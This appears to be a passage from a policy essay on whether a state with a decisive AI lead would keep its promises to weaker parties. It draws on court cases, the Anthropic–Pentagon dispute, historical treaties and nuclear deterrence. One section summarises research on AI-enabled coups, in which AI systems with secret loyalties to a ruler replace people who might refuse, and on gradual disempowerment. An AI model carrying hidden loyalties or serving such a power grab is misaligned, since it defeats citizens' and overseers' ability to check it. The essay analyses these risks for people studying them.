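An audience cost also reassures an adversary only if the adversary expects it. *Audience Costs in the Eyes of an Adversary* (Takei, Moon and Imada, 2026) tested this on 1,404 Americans. Earlier experiments usually asked people to judge their own leader, but this one put them in the position of people threatened by a foreign leader and asked how that leader's own public would react if he backed down. They correctly expected him to lose support at home, but they expected about the same loss whether or not he led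 a democracy. If people in China think the same way, American democracy does not make American promises any more believable to them. The respondents were members of the public, though, and officials who study the United States may see more of a difference.

The evidence from real alliances is no clearer. Some research finds that alliances between democracies last longer and that democracies violate the terms less often. But Gartzke and Gleditsch (2004) examined whether states actually intervened to help their allies, and their results suggest that democracies are less reliable. Nieman and Gibler (2023), in *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners*, argue that reliability depends on a state's strategic situation and its opportunities to renege rather than its domestic institutions. Their argument fits the theory of self-enforcing agreements well and suggests that a constitution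 cannot replace leverage.

Legislative approval does more to stop a president from joining a treaty than from leaving it. In his first term, Trump left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty with Russia and the Treaty on Open Skies without asking for the consent of the Senate, which had approved both. Officials may resist such decisions from within. In *Trump 2.0*, Mohanty and Ranjan (2026) report the legal scholar Harold Koh's view that American and international officials blunted several of Trump's first-term policies this way, but think Trump has been overcoming that resistance in his second term.

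The decision could also bypass Congress altogether. Under the War Powers Resolution, a president who uses force must report it within 48 hours and end the hostilities within 60 days unless Congress approves them. Patell and Guest note that government lawyers held that American air strikes in Libya in 2011 were not "hostilities" for this purpose. One bill to give Congress a larger role covered combat that involves members of the armed forces and lasts more than a week. A fast attack by AI-derived weapons might meet neither condition. In extraordinary circumstances, a president can also limit notice of a covert operation to eight members of Congress. Patell and Guest suggest closing these gaps, for instance by barring the most secretive kind of weapons programme for anything derived from AI. More people would then at least know of a breach in time to object.

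### The tariff ruling

The American courts gave these ideas a good test in February 2026. Trump had imposed tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China in 2025, and later on most other countries, under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that lets the president regulate imports in an emergency.

On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court held by six votes to three, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorise tariffs. Trump gave up the emergency tariffs, but on the day of the ruling he announced a new 10% tariff on imports from nearly all countries under section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974. That section allows a tariff of up to 15% for 150 days, after which Congress must approve any extension.

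So a president obeyed judges who could not force him to, on a policy he cared about a great deal. The replacement was also weaker, because it had a ceiling and an end date, and he could not raise it at will against one country. He was restrained without any foreign government having to act.

But the Court was enforcing Congress's power over taxation. It did not rule on whether the United States had broken its trade agreement with Canada and Mexico, and if Congress had clearly authorised the same tariffs, that agreement would not have protected the two countries from them. The plaintiffs were American, including a maker of educational toys, a wine importer and a dozen state governments. Foreign exporters benefited because American importers were paying the tariffs, much as Dutch investors had benefited from the interests of British bondholders. When a breach harms nobody at home, there may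 be nobody with a reason or a right to sue.

The case also took almost a year, and the government kept collecting the tariffs in the meantime. It can refund tariffs, but a ruling a year after an attack on another country's weapons or AI projects would be much less useful.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The second test concerned a supplier, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic asked the government for assurances that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could endanger the security of government systems.

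In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a designation under one law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation under another law by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported that month. The ruling still stood in mid-November.

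The appeals ruling suggests that AI companies would struggle to hold a government to its word. To do so, a company would have to keep some control over what its models will do for the government, and the court accepted that such control can be a reason to exclude the company. The government also had other suppliers. Patell and Guest mention Pentagon awards to Google, OpenAI and xAI as well as Anthropic. A company that refuses alone is as weak as a single medieval merchant boycotting a ruler. If all the leading developers had insisted on the same limits, the government would have had much more to lose by rejecting them.

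The California decision offers some protection, since a company that can object publicly without being punished can warn others. But the decision protects what the company says, and even a complete victory for Anthropic would not oblige the Pentagon to accept its limits or buy from it. The dispute also did not concern a promise to another state. One of the two limits would have protected only Americans, and foreigners might have benefited from the other without being party to it.

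### A ruler who no longer needs people

Soldiers, officials, taxpayers and suppliers can restrain a ruler because he cannot do without them. North and Weingast cite research by John Veitch on medieval lenders, which found that kings generally repaid their debts, but that several of the great confiscations came after a new and more plentiful source of money had appeared. Edward I of England took the wealth of the Jews after Italian merchants began operating on a larger scale, and Philip IV of France did the same to the Templars in similar circumstances. AI could become a new source of nearly everything a government now gets from its people.

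*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, applies this to the seizure of power. A coup has always needed many people's cooperation, and some of them may refuse or warn others. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, a head of state could use systems loyal only to him in place of people who might refuse. Davidson and his co-authors also worry that somebody could build secret loyalties into AI systems used across the government, or that a few people could get exclusive access to the most powerful systems.

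In Myerson's model, such a ruler would need no captains, so he would have no reason to set up a court that could depose him. The officials in Dragu and Polborn's account would no longer have to guess what their colleagues will do, because most of those colleagues would be machines. Any government with enough chips and factories could have the standing army that the Stuarts lacked.

A ruler's need for revenue can constrain him as much as the threat of force. Myerson's *Capitalist Investment and Political Liberalization* (2008) studies a ruler whose subjects won't invest because he might seize what they build. Giving up some political control reassures them and raises his revenue, but it also makes him easier to remove. If machines he controlled produced most of his revenue, he would have much less to gain from reassuring them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025)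 argues that states could lose their incentive to accommodate citizens without a coup. States have had to take account of their citizens partly because they need their taxes, work and military service. As AI reduces that need, governments could slowly stop responding to citizens even if elections and courts remain.

This loss would be gradual and perhaps never complete. People would still have to run the data centres, maintain the weapons and decide what the AI systems are for, and they could refuse. But there might be only a few hundred of them, compared with hundreds of thousands in an army, and a ruler can easily watch, pay or replace a few hundred people. And their refusal would help foreigners only if the people refusing cared about the promise.

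### Dividing access by law

One reply is that the law could prevent any single leader from controlling all of the AI. Davidson and his co-authors recommend giving several institutions access to the most capable systems, so that no small group has exclusive access. A legislature could use its own systems to audit the executive's, a court could get independent technical advice, and the armed forces could buy from several developers and use each developer's systems to check the others'.

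Research on dictatorships supports part of this. Meng argues in *Accessing the State* that institutions constrain a leader only when they give other members of the elite access to the state, because this strengthens possible challengers and leaves the leader less discretion over power and resources. By her standard, a committee that reads reports about the government's AI would do little, but one with its own AI systems and the authority to cut off the executive's might do a good deal.

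The English settlement worked in a similar way. Only the Crown could propose spending, and only Parliament could grant the money. In 1641 Parliament had also dismantled the central apparatus the Crown had used to enforce its changes to people's property. North and Weingast argue that the absence of this apparatus later restrained Parliament as well as the king, because anyone who tried to rebuild it would have met opposition from many sides. By analogy, an AI-run army or police force would be easier to keep divided from the beginning than to divide after one office controls all of it.

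A law that divides access still needs someone to enforce it. The institutions it protects have to notice when one of them is gathering too much power, agree that this is a breach, and act while they still can. If one has a system six months ahead of the others', the others may be unable to do so. Courts also tend to defer to the executive on national security, and the appeals ruling on Anthropic suggests that judges may treat a rival source of control over military AI as a danger in itself.

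Even a division of power that worked perfectly would be designed to protect Americans from each other. North and Weingast found that the English government could break its promises to wealth holders only if the wealth holders' own representatives agreed. A promise to a foreign country likewise holds only while at least one institution that can block a breach wants to keep it. Congress, the courts and the armed forces could each have excellent AI systems, keep one another in check for decades, and still agree that the United States no longer owes China anything.

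## What became of promises when the weaker side lost its leverage?

Several states have made promises to weaker partners and later needed those partners much less. If the condition for self-enforcement is right, these promises should have started to fail once the weaker side had little left to withhold. The cases from ancient Greece, the American frontier and Hong Kong broadly fit this prediction, though each has other explanations. Finland's promise to the Åland Islands has lasted for a century and is harder to explain.

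### The allies who stopped building ships

In 478 BC, after the Greeks drove back a Persian invasion, many cities around the Aegean chose Athens to lead them in continuing the war. Historians call this alliance the Delian League, after the island of Delos, where it kept its treasury. Thucydides writes in *History of the Peloponnesian War* that the members began as independent allies who acted on the resolutions of a common congress. Athens decided which cities would send ships and which would pay money, and initially set the total payment at 460 talents of silver.

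An ally's ships protected it against Athens as well as Persia. Blackman, in *The Athenian Navy and Allied Naval Contributions in the Pentecontaetia*, thinks quite a large number of cities supplied ships at first, though he can name only Lesbos, Chios and Samos with certainty and considers Thasos very probable.

Over the next few decades most of the allies switched from supplying ships to paying money. Thucydides blames the allies, who wanted to avoid serving far from home. Athens spent the money on its own navy, so that "a revolt always found them without resources or experience for war". A city that supplied ships could weaken the League's fleet by withdrawing them, and could then use them to defend itself. Once it had switched to money, it could stop paying but would still face the ships its earlier payments had bought.

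Naxos left the League in about 470 BC, and Athens besieged it and forced it to rejoin. Thucydides calls this the first time the League broke its agreement by subjugating an ally. In 454 the Athenians moved the treasury to Athens, and by 431 only Chios and Lesbos still supplied their own ships.

A fleet alone was not enough for an ally to break away from Athens. Thasos revolted in 465, Samos in 440 and Mytilene, the largest city on Lesbos, in 428. All three had ships and held out for months or years, but Athens defeated them and took their fleets. Chios, however, revolted in 412, the year after Athens lost much of its navy in Sicily, and with Spartan help it stayed free despite an Athenian siege.

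Thucydides has Mytilene's envoys ask Sparta for help and explain why the allies had not stopped Athens earlier. The League had too many voting members to unite. Athens had also taken the stronger allies along against the weaker ones, which left the stronger ones isolated when their turn came. The envoys think Athens spared Mytilene for so long partly because Mytilene's presence on League campaigns made them look voluntary, and partly because its fleet might have joined another power. They conclude that an alliance is safe only when both sides fear each other equally.

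The envoys wanted Spartan help and had reason to make Athens look bad, but Thucydides tells much the same story in his own voice. The envoys also say that their fears began once Athens relaxed its hostility to Persia, which suggests a rival explanation. As the Persian danger receded, the League became less valuable to its members, and more of them would have wanted to leave even if Athens had treated them well. Athens then had to choose between letting the League dissolve and holding it together by force. The allies' lack of ships helps explain why force worked, but the fading Persian threat may also help explain why Athens needed it.

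### A charter against a second empire

Athens lost its empire in 404 BC when Sparta won the Peloponnesian War. A generation later Sparta was bullying the other Greeks, and Athens needed allies, but the states it hoped to recruit remembered how it had treated its former ones. Early in 377 the Athenian assembly passed a decree, proposed by a citizen named Aristoteles, that survives on stone. Its stated aim, in Attic Inscriptions Online's translation, *Decree inviting states to join the Second Athenian League, 378/7 BC*, is to make the Spartans leave the Greeks free.

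The decree promised that each member could keep whatever constitution it wanted, would have no garrison or governor, and would pay no tribute. The Athenians gave up all the property they held in members' territory, and no Athenian could acquire a house or land there again. If an Athenian did, any ally could report him to the allies' representatives, who would sell the property and split the proceeds equally between the informer and the allies. Anyone who proposed to annul any part of the decree would lose his civic rights and property and stand trial before the Athenians and the allies, with death or exile as the penalty.

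These provisions are good by the standards of the earlier theory because they define a breach clearly, pay people to report one, and let the allies share in the punishment. But the penalty applied only to anyone who proposed to annul the promises, and the assembly could send a garrison to an island without annulling anything.

In 371 the Thebans crushed the Spartan army at Leuctra, and the League lost its main purpose. Within two years Athens had allied with Sparta against Thebes, one of the League's first members. In 365 Athens captured Samos, which did not belong to the League, and sent settlers there. It also put down revolts on Keos, a small island near the Athenian coast. Attic Inscriptions Online's *Decree making arrangements for Ioulis on Keos, 363/2 BC* records an order that the town of Ioulis, a League member, pay Athens three talents by a fixed month. If it failed to pay, Athenian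 collectors would exact the money.

In 357, Chios, Rhodes, Kos and Byzantium left the League and fought Athens with the support of Mausolus, the ruler of Caria on the nearby mainland. Athens lost two naval battles and accepted their independence in 355, after the Persian king threatened to intervene. During the war, Athens put a garrison on the island of Andros, another League member.

Historians disagree about how badly Athens behaved. Jack Cargill argued in a 1981 book on the League that Athens largely kept its word to members. In his account, the settlers went to places outside the League, garrisons were few and mostly limited to wartime, and members' payments were contributions to common defence rather than the old tribute. Other historians think Athens had only given tribute a politer name. Charles Hamilton's *Isocrates, IG ii2 43, Greek Propaganda and Imperialism* (1980) holds that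 the League soon led to a revival of Athenian imperialism. Many members left both before and during the war, as *The Second Athenian League* (2016) points out, and scholars still argue about why.

If Cargill is right, Athens kept its promise after its original reason for making it had gone. But most of the allies probably still had leverage, so this is not strong evidence that promises survive the loss of it. Athens was much poorer than in the fifth century and had Thebes and Persia to worry about, and the larger allies could leave, as four of them did. The clearest cases of interference were on Keos and Andros, small islands close to Athens that had little chance of resisting.

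### The United States and the Native nations

In its early treaties, the United States generally promised Native nations that they would keep the land they had not ceded. Carlos, Feir and Redish (2022), in *Indigenous Nations and the Development of the U.S. Economy*, argue that these nations then had the stronger bargaining position. The federal government had little money and no standing army, and it feared that the nations would side with a European power. By 1790 it had concluded that buying land was cheaper than seizing it. Thomas Jefferson wrote in 1792 that he would rather send troops against white intruders on Native land than fight an Indian war, because the taxes needed for the war would be a thousand times the value of the intruders' settlements.

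The government's weakness also made its promises hard to keep. *Governing the United States and Tribal Rights* describes how George Washington, fearing war, ordered General Josiah Harmar to evict Americans who had settled on treaty land. Harmar evicted some, but more kept coming. By 1786 the Haudenosaunee, Cherokee, Shawnee and several other nations had formed an alliance in response. The nations' leverage gave American leaders a good reason to keep the treaties, but those leaders could not control their own citizens.

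The balance of power then shifted heavily against the Native nations. Britain abandoned its Native allies after the War of 1812, and the settler population grew from under 3 million in 1780 to 38 million by 1870.

Spirling (2012), in *U.S. Treaty Making with American Indians*, measured how the terms of the agreements changed. He digitised almost 600 of them, dating from 1784 to 1911, including some that Congress had rejected. A program compared their wording and found the single scale along which they differed most. Words such as "peace" and "friendship" were typical of one end, and "relinquish" and "reservation" of the other. Using well-known agreements as a guide, he interpreted the scale as measuring how harsh the United States' demands for land and resources were.

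*US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential* (Spirling, 2014) reports that treaty terms grew harsher for Native nations in the 1820s. Spirling found little sign that taking away the president's power to negotiate these treaties, as Congress did in 1871, made the terms better or worse, though historians had often treated that change as the turning point. He concludes that when one side has overwhelming power, particular institutional arrangements make little difference to what the weaker side gets.

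That conclusion goes somewhat further than Spirling's evidence. The 1871 reform moved authority from one group of American politicians to another, so it doesn't test an institution that gives the weaker side a real veto. The terms were already harsh by then, which left less room for them to get worse. His scale also measures what the United States demanded in each new agreement, and a state could demand a great deal while keeping all its earlier promises.

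Carlos and her co-authors studied 1,855 present-day counties in which Native nations first ceded land to the United States between 1790 and 1871. A cession became more likely when settlers moved into a neighbouring county, even at low densities and after allowing for the number of settlers in the county itself. This fits a loss of Native bargaining power, which left the United States with less to fear from taking land. But more settlers also meant more demand for land, so the United States had more to gain by taking it.

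The difference between Michigan and Georgia suggests that the temptation to break promises mattered a good deal. In the 1830s officials urged the Native communities of Michigan to move west, but most refused, and only 651 of about 8,000 people went. Carlos and colleagues think these communities were more successful than others probably because fewer settlers wanted their land. The Cherokee in Georgia had productive farms, and prospectors had found gold on part of their territory. In 1832 the Supreme Court held that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land, but Georgia kept up the pressure with President Andrew Jackson's support. In 1835 a minority of Cherokee signed a removal treaty that their own government rejected, and three years later the army marched the nation west.

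Other promises failed before they took effect. In 1851 more than a hundred nations in California signed 18 treaties, giving up about 66.5 million acres and keeping about 8.5 million. The Senate rejected the treaties and kept them secret, and the nations lost their land without compensation. Senator John Weller of California said that some of the reserved land contained minerals, and that once miners wanted it "the whole Army of the United States could not expel the intruders". Jefferson, by contrast, had preferred in 1792 to use the army against such intruders.

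In 1871, Congress used one line in a spending bill to end treaty-making with Native American tribes. According to *Reservations and Federal Power*, it could do this because the federal government had grown much stronger. Congress also promised to honour the roughly 368 treaties it had already ratified (*1871*, American Indian magazine).

In *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), the U.S. Supreme Court let Congress break a treaty promise to the Kiowa and Comanche. In 1867 the United States had promised them that no cession of their reservation would be valid unless three-quarters of the adult men signed it. In 1892 federal negotiators collected signatures for the sale of more than 2 million acres but fell short of three-quarters, and some signers said interpreters had misled them. Congress approved the sale anyway in 1900. Lone Wolf, a Kiowa chief, sued, and the Court ruled against him without a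 dissent. It held that Congress had full authority over tribal affairs, including the power to break a treaty, and that courts must presume Congress had acted in good faith.

The treaties later regained some force. Origins' *Treaties and Sovereign Performances, from Westphalia to Standing Rock* notes that they remain legally valid. In *McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that Congress had never clearly abolished the Creek Nation's reservation, which covers much of eastern Oklahoma, so the majority would "hold the government to its word". The Creek had no army or foreign ally, but they had access to American courts, and their members were American citizens. The ruling mainly concerned which government could prosecute crimes on the reservation, and it did not return the land to its former owners. The Court also accepted that Congress could still break the promise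 if it said so plainly.

### Hong Kong

In the Joint Declaration of 1984, China promised Britain that Hong Kong would have a high degree of autonomy for fifty years after returning to Chinese rule in 1997. Hong Kong would keep its own courts, its capitalist economy and its freedoms of speech and assembly. It could never have defended itself against China, and Deng Xiaoping had told Margaret Thatcher so during the negotiations. Its leverage was economic, because it had the capital, the port and the foreign connections that China, then a poor country, needed.

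China's economy then grew so fast that Hong Kong became a small part of it.

| Year | Hong Kong's GDP relative to the mainland's | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | about 18% | Britain hands Hong Kong to China |
| 2003 | about 10% | The Hong Kong government withdraws a national security bill after some 500,000 people march |
| 2012 | about 3% | It drops a plan for compulsory patriotic education after protests |
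| 2019 | about 2.5% | It withdraws a bill allowing extradition to the mainland after months of mass protest |
| 2020 | about 2.3% | Beijing imposes its own national security law |

Beijing imposed the 2020 national security law without going through Hong Kong's legislature. The law created broadly defined crimes of secession, subversion, terrorism and collusion with foreign forces, with sentences of up to life in prison, and let mainland security agents open an office in the city. The next year Beijing reduced the directly elected seats in the legislature from half to less than a quarter. Britain called both measures breaches of the Joint Declaration. China denies this. Its foreign ministry had said in 2017 that the declaration was a historical document with no practical significance.

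The decline in Hong Kong's GDP relative to mainland China's alone doesn't explain the timing of Beijing's crackdown. Nearly all of that decline had happened by 2012, yet the local government gave way to protesters that year and again in 2019. Two other changes came closer to the crackdown. Xi Jinping, who took over the Communist Party in late 2012, tightened control across the whole country. The 2019 protests also became violent, and some protesters called for independence, which Beijing had never promised to allow. A government that sees a threat to its rule may act even if it expects to lose a lot of money.

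A similar crackdown in Hong Kong in 1997 would have put much more of China's economy at risk. The city's relative economic decline probably made the crackdown less dangerous for Beijing, while the protests and Xi's leadership help explain its timing.

Beijing let Hong Kong keep its own currency, free movement of capital and separate customs territory, and the city's courts still decide commercial disputes under the common law. Foreign investors use the city to reach the mainland, and mainland companies use it to raise money abroad, so China would have lost something by abolishing these arrangements. The parts of the promise that disappeared were mostly those that protected Beijing's opponents. This pattern supports the theory better than the GDP figures do, although Beijing might have wanted to keep a financial centre even if it had promised nothing.

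### Åland

Åland is a group of Swedish-speaking islands between Finland and Sweden. When Finland became independent in 1917, most Ålanders wanted to join Sweden instead. The two governments took the dispute to the League of Nations, which in 1921 awarded the islands to Finland on condition that it guarantee self-government and Swedish-language schools and protect local ownership of land. If Ålanders thought Finland had broken these promises, their complaints could go to the League's council. A separate treaty kept the islands demilitarised and neutral.

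The League dissolved in 1946, and no other body took over its guarantee to Åland. About 30,000 people live on the islands today, roughly half a percent of Finland's population, and they have no army. Still, Finland's parliament extended the islands' powers through new autonomy acts in 1951 and 1991. When Finland joined the European Union in 1995, Ålanders voted separately on joining, and a special protocol protected their restrictions on buying land.

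Finnish law partly explains why Finland has respected Åland's autonomy. The Finnish parliament can change the autonomy act only by the procedure for amending the constitution, and Åland's own parliament has to agree by a two-thirds majority. This is a stronger version of the veto that the Kiowa and Comanche had on paper. But the Finnish parliament wrote the rule, so it can't be the whole explanation.

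Ålanders also have allies inside and outside the country. About one in twenty Finns speaks Swedish as a first language, most of them on the mainland, and their party has sat in most Finnish governments since the war. A government that broke its promise to Åland would probably alarm these voters too. Sweden, one of Finland's closest partners, would also have noticed a breach. The Soviet Union and later Russia had a strong interest in keeping the islands demilitarised, but that interest did less to protect schools or local government.

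Finland also had little to gain by breaking its promise. The islands have no great mineral wealth, and their autonomy threatens nobody's hold on power in Helsinki. After a few decades, many Finns may have come to see this autonomy as part of how their country works. Modest leverage may therefore have been enough. Åland shows that a promise can outlive its official guarantor and that the weaker side doesn't need much power of its own. But Finland spent most of this period next to a much stronger neighbour and depended heavily on good relations with the rest of Scandinavia, so Åland doesn't show whether a state that nobody could hurt would keep such a promise.

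### Do shifts in power predict broken alliances?

Famous cases can mislead because people remember betrayals better than promises that states kept. In *Premature Alliance Termination*, Leeds and Savun (2006) examined 304 bilateral military alliances signed from 1816 to 1989. Of these, 105 ended when a member violated or renounced the agreement, and 75 when the members replaced it with one containing different obligations. Another 47 expired on schedule, and 33 ended when a member lost its independence to a third state. The other 44 were still in force or had continued under a new agreement with the same obligations.

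Leeds and Savun measured each state's power as its share of the world's total military, industrial and demographic resources. They counted a change if either member's share rose or fell by more than 10% after the signing. After such a change, the risk that the alliance would end early in any given year was 88% higher. Their estimates for violations alone imply a risk about 2.5 times as high, with a plausible range from about 1.4 to 4.6. They found no clear effect on renegotiation, though one might expect members to adjust an outdated bargain rather than break it.

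| Feature of the alliance | Risk that it ends in violation |
|---|---|
| Either member's power has changed by more than 10% | About 2.5 times as high |
| One member is a major power and the other is not | 59% lower |
| It also covers non-military cooperation | 62% lower |
| It required formal ratification | No clear difference |
| It requires military coordination in peacetime | About twice as high |

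States broke unequal alliances less often than equal ones, which is consistent with the repeated game. The usual explanation is that the minor power offers something other than military strength, such as bases or political support, that the major power can't easily replace. Violations become more likely when conditions change after the signing. States also broke alliances less often when the agreement included non-military cooperation, which fits the theory because they had more to lose. The results for ratification and military coordination give less reason to hope that formal procedures or joint planning will hold a state to its promise.

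This is only a partial test of what happens when a weaker side loses leverage. The measure of power treats rises and falls alike, and the data do not identify which member broke the agreement. A very small state can also pass the 10% threshold without changing the balance between the two members much. Leeds and Savun count an alliance as continuing if both governments say it is still in force, even if one appears to have violated it. A weak state that is afraid to accuse its protector could therefore make their alliance look more reliable than it is.

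### How much history can prove

Leeds and Savun's sample includes alliances in which power stayed roughly constant, so they can compare these with alliances in which it shifted. The individual cases allow no such comparison, which makes it hard to know how many of the promises would have failed even if power had not shifted. Most of the Greek, American and Chinese promises were decades old when they failed, and leaders, enemies and economies all change over that much time.

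A breach may cause a loss of leverage as well as result from one. Athens grew stronger partly by subduing its allies, and each land cession left a Native nation less able to resist the next. Carlos and colleagues note that losing territory can weaken a society's ability to enforce its own rules and eventually split the society. Early breaches are therefore especially important to the weaker side, because it may never again be in such a good position to respond.

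The record is also biased because states choose which promises to make. A weak state that expects its partner to become much stronger might refuse the deal, demand payment in advance or look for another protector, so the bargains that looked most likely to fail are often missing. But some weak parties sign bad agreements because they have no alternative. Britain's lease on most of Hong Kong's territory was due to expire in 1997 whatever Britain did, so the failure of the promise it obtained is weak evidence about promises that a state is free to reject.

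A written veto did not protect the Kiowa and Comanche, and the threat of death for anyone who tried to repeal the Athenian charter did not keep a garrison off Andros. These two cases are enough to show that strong wording cannot by itself bind a state. Showing that leverage is always necessary is much harder, because it would require a search for promises that survived without any. Åland and *McGirt* come fairly close to being examples, but in both cases the weaker side still had friends whom the stronger side's leaders had some reason to respect.

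## Would a decisive lead in AI remove the leverage that remains?

In the earlier repeated game, a hegemon keeps making a transfer *s* as long as *s* ≤ *δ*(*b* − *v* + *k*), where *b* is the value of others' cooperation, *v* its outside option and *k* the harm they could do. A lead in AI could change all three terms. Machines might supply what the hegemon now buys abroad, which would raise *v*, and they might improve its defenses, which would lower *k*. The effect on *b* is harder to predict, because a country with a huge supply of artificial workers may at first have more use for foreign factories and raw materials, and only later stop needing them.

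### What nuclear weapons can enforce

Nuclear weapons are the most disputed source of leverage. They deter an attack if enough of them would survive it to devastate the attacker in return, an ability called a second strike. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, argued in Foreign Affairs in 2025 that AI is unlikely to take this ability away from the major nuclear powers soon, and explained why at length in an interview with 80,000 Hours. America's economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and the United States and South Korea together produce roughly a thousand times as much as North Korea. Yet the United States has little power to make either country give way on something it cares about enough.

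But Russia and North Korea can't use their nuclear weapons to make the United States share its wealth. A threat to start a nuclear war over an unpaid share of AI profits would be hard to believe, since carrying it out would probably destroy the country that made it. So *k* is enormous for a promise not to conquer a nuclear-armed state, but it may be close to zero for a promise to give that state a fifth of the gains from AI. Even if retaliation stays credible, it protects only the leader's promise in Aschenbrenner's bargain to leave its rivals alone. It also does much less for the great majority of countries, which have no nuclear weapons of their own.

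### Could the leader destroy the weapons first?

Aschenbrenner thinks that a lead of a couple of years in superintelligence would bring complete dominance, even over nuclear powers. In Situational Awareness he describes sensors that can find the quietest submarines, millions of mouse-sized drones that sabotage an enemy's nuclear forces from inside its country, and robot factories that build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. His historical example is the 1991 Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition was perhaps 20 or 30 years ahead in military technology. It lost 292 people, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. However, Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the war shows how much a technological lead can do against a conventional army, but not whether it can defeat a nuclear one.

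Pimpale (2026) gives a more detailed version of the argument in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*. An attacker would have to stop its rival from launching on warning (firing as soon as sensors detect an attack), destroy every submarine, mobile launcher and silo, and shoot down any remaining missiles. It would also have to overcome its own leaders' reluctance to use nuclear weapons. He believes cost has been the main obstacle, and that AI could remove it by the mid-2030s.

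Submarines are the hardest targets. Pimpale proposes large groups of radar satellites, which can sometimes detect the surface wake of a moving submarine. Satellites with lasers could detect even a stationary submarine down to about 200 metres, but only in clear weather. He accepts that both methods would give only occasional sightings, so underwater drones would have to track submarines continuously.

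Winter-Levy doubts that this would work well enough. The search area is tens of millions of square miles, seawater blocks radar, and most underwater drones have little endurance. Some sensors would have to sit in waters where the other side could sabotage them. A navy can also jam sensors or play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. Each submarine may carry up to 200 warheads, so missing one could be a disaster. He cites the researcher Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least the next 20 years.

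That forecast depends heavily on how fast research moves. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) describe a hypothetical scenario in which, by 2030, AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster, so that twenty years of ordinary progress would take two. The same acceleration could help the side that is hiding, if it has access to similar AI. Building the sensors and putting them in the sea could also take much longer than inventing them.

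Mobile missile launchers look more vulnerable. China has paraded its launchers through Beijing, so there are plenty of pictures to train a program to recognise them. An attacker doesn't need to know a launcher's exact position, because it can bombard the whole area where the launcher might be, and AI could make that area much smaller. The defender's options are mostly simple, such as hanging nets over roads, building decoys and driving faster. In a crisis, it could also shoot down the satellites used to find its launchers.

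The attacker has to destroy all of these weapons at almost the same moment. Suppose the rival has ten missile submarines, and the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. Its chance of destroying all ten is only about 60%. At 99% each, the chance is about 90%, and the attacker must also destroy the silos and trucks. If the outcomes are linked, the chance of complete success may be higher, but one successful trick by the defender could then save several submarines.

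*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) has a formula for how large the prize must be before a first strike is worth the risk:

*V* = (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*

Here *V* is the value of success at which the attacker is indifferent between striking and waiting, *π* is its chance of success, *D* is the damage it suffers if it fails, and *I* is what it spends on the attempt. If *D* is 100 and *I* is 1, *V* is about 68 with a 60% chance of success, about 12 with a 90% chance, and only about 2 with a 99% chance. Deterrence can therefore weaken a great deal even if the attacker is not certain of success. The paper assumes that the winner of the AI race would face no credible retaliation, an assumption that Winter-Levy and Lalwani dispute.

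A government would also have to believe its own estimate of *π*, which it could not test by rehearsing an attack on every submarine in another country's navy. Lalwani asks whether a president who was told that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons would accept this without question, and whether he would then risk American cities on it.

Experts also disagree about how much certainty a state needs. Many academics think that a strike that destroyed 90% of Russia's or China's weapons would be useless, because the remaining 10% would still devastate the United States. American policy has long given more weight to limiting the damage, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. The more a leader values limiting the damage, the sooner better AI would weaken the other side's deterrent.

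### Interceptors and launch orders

A leader that can't destroy every missile might try to shoot down the rest. An interceptor has less than half an hour to hit a target moving through space at about 20 times the speed of sound, perhaps among decoys. According to Winter-Levy, the United States has discussed spending around $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but certainly not Russia's.

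Pimpale thinks AI could make missile defence cheaper than attack. In his illustration, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, so the defence loses any spending race. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000, the defence would win. But that is a hundredfold fall, and elsewhere in the article he predicts that military hardware will become only about ten times cheaper. That would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same as the missile. A much richer country could still win a spending race at equal prices, though less easily than his example suggests.

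Even the tenfold fall looks hard to reach on Pimpale's figures. Research and administration make up about half of spending at one of the two rocket companies he examines and about 70% at the other. If AI did all of that work for nothing, total costs would fall by a factor of between two and a little over three. To reach a factor of ten, the leader would also have to cut most of the cost of materials, components and production. Pimpale points out that many components are expensive because of the engineering and testing behind them. A device that satellites use to tell which way they are facing can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. AI could therefore save more than the accounts imply, but we can only guess how much more.

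A state can also get around missile defence by delivering a nuclear weapon without a missile. Russia is developing a nuclear-powered torpedo called Poseidon that may be able to travel thousands of miles, and a desperate state could try to smuggle a bomb into a port.

The last possibility is to block the launch order. Goldstein and Salib, writing in Lawfare, note that American nuclear weapons cannot be hacked directly because they are not connected to any network, but the systems that transmit launch orders might be. Winter-Levy thinks hacking is the most plausible way for AI to weaken these command networks, and also the most uncertain. An attacker would have trouble testing its software against the real network without revealing itself. Some countries have also prepared for losing contact. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander what to do if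 the country has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to launch a retaliatory strike automatically if its leaders were dead.

### Could the weaker side keep up?

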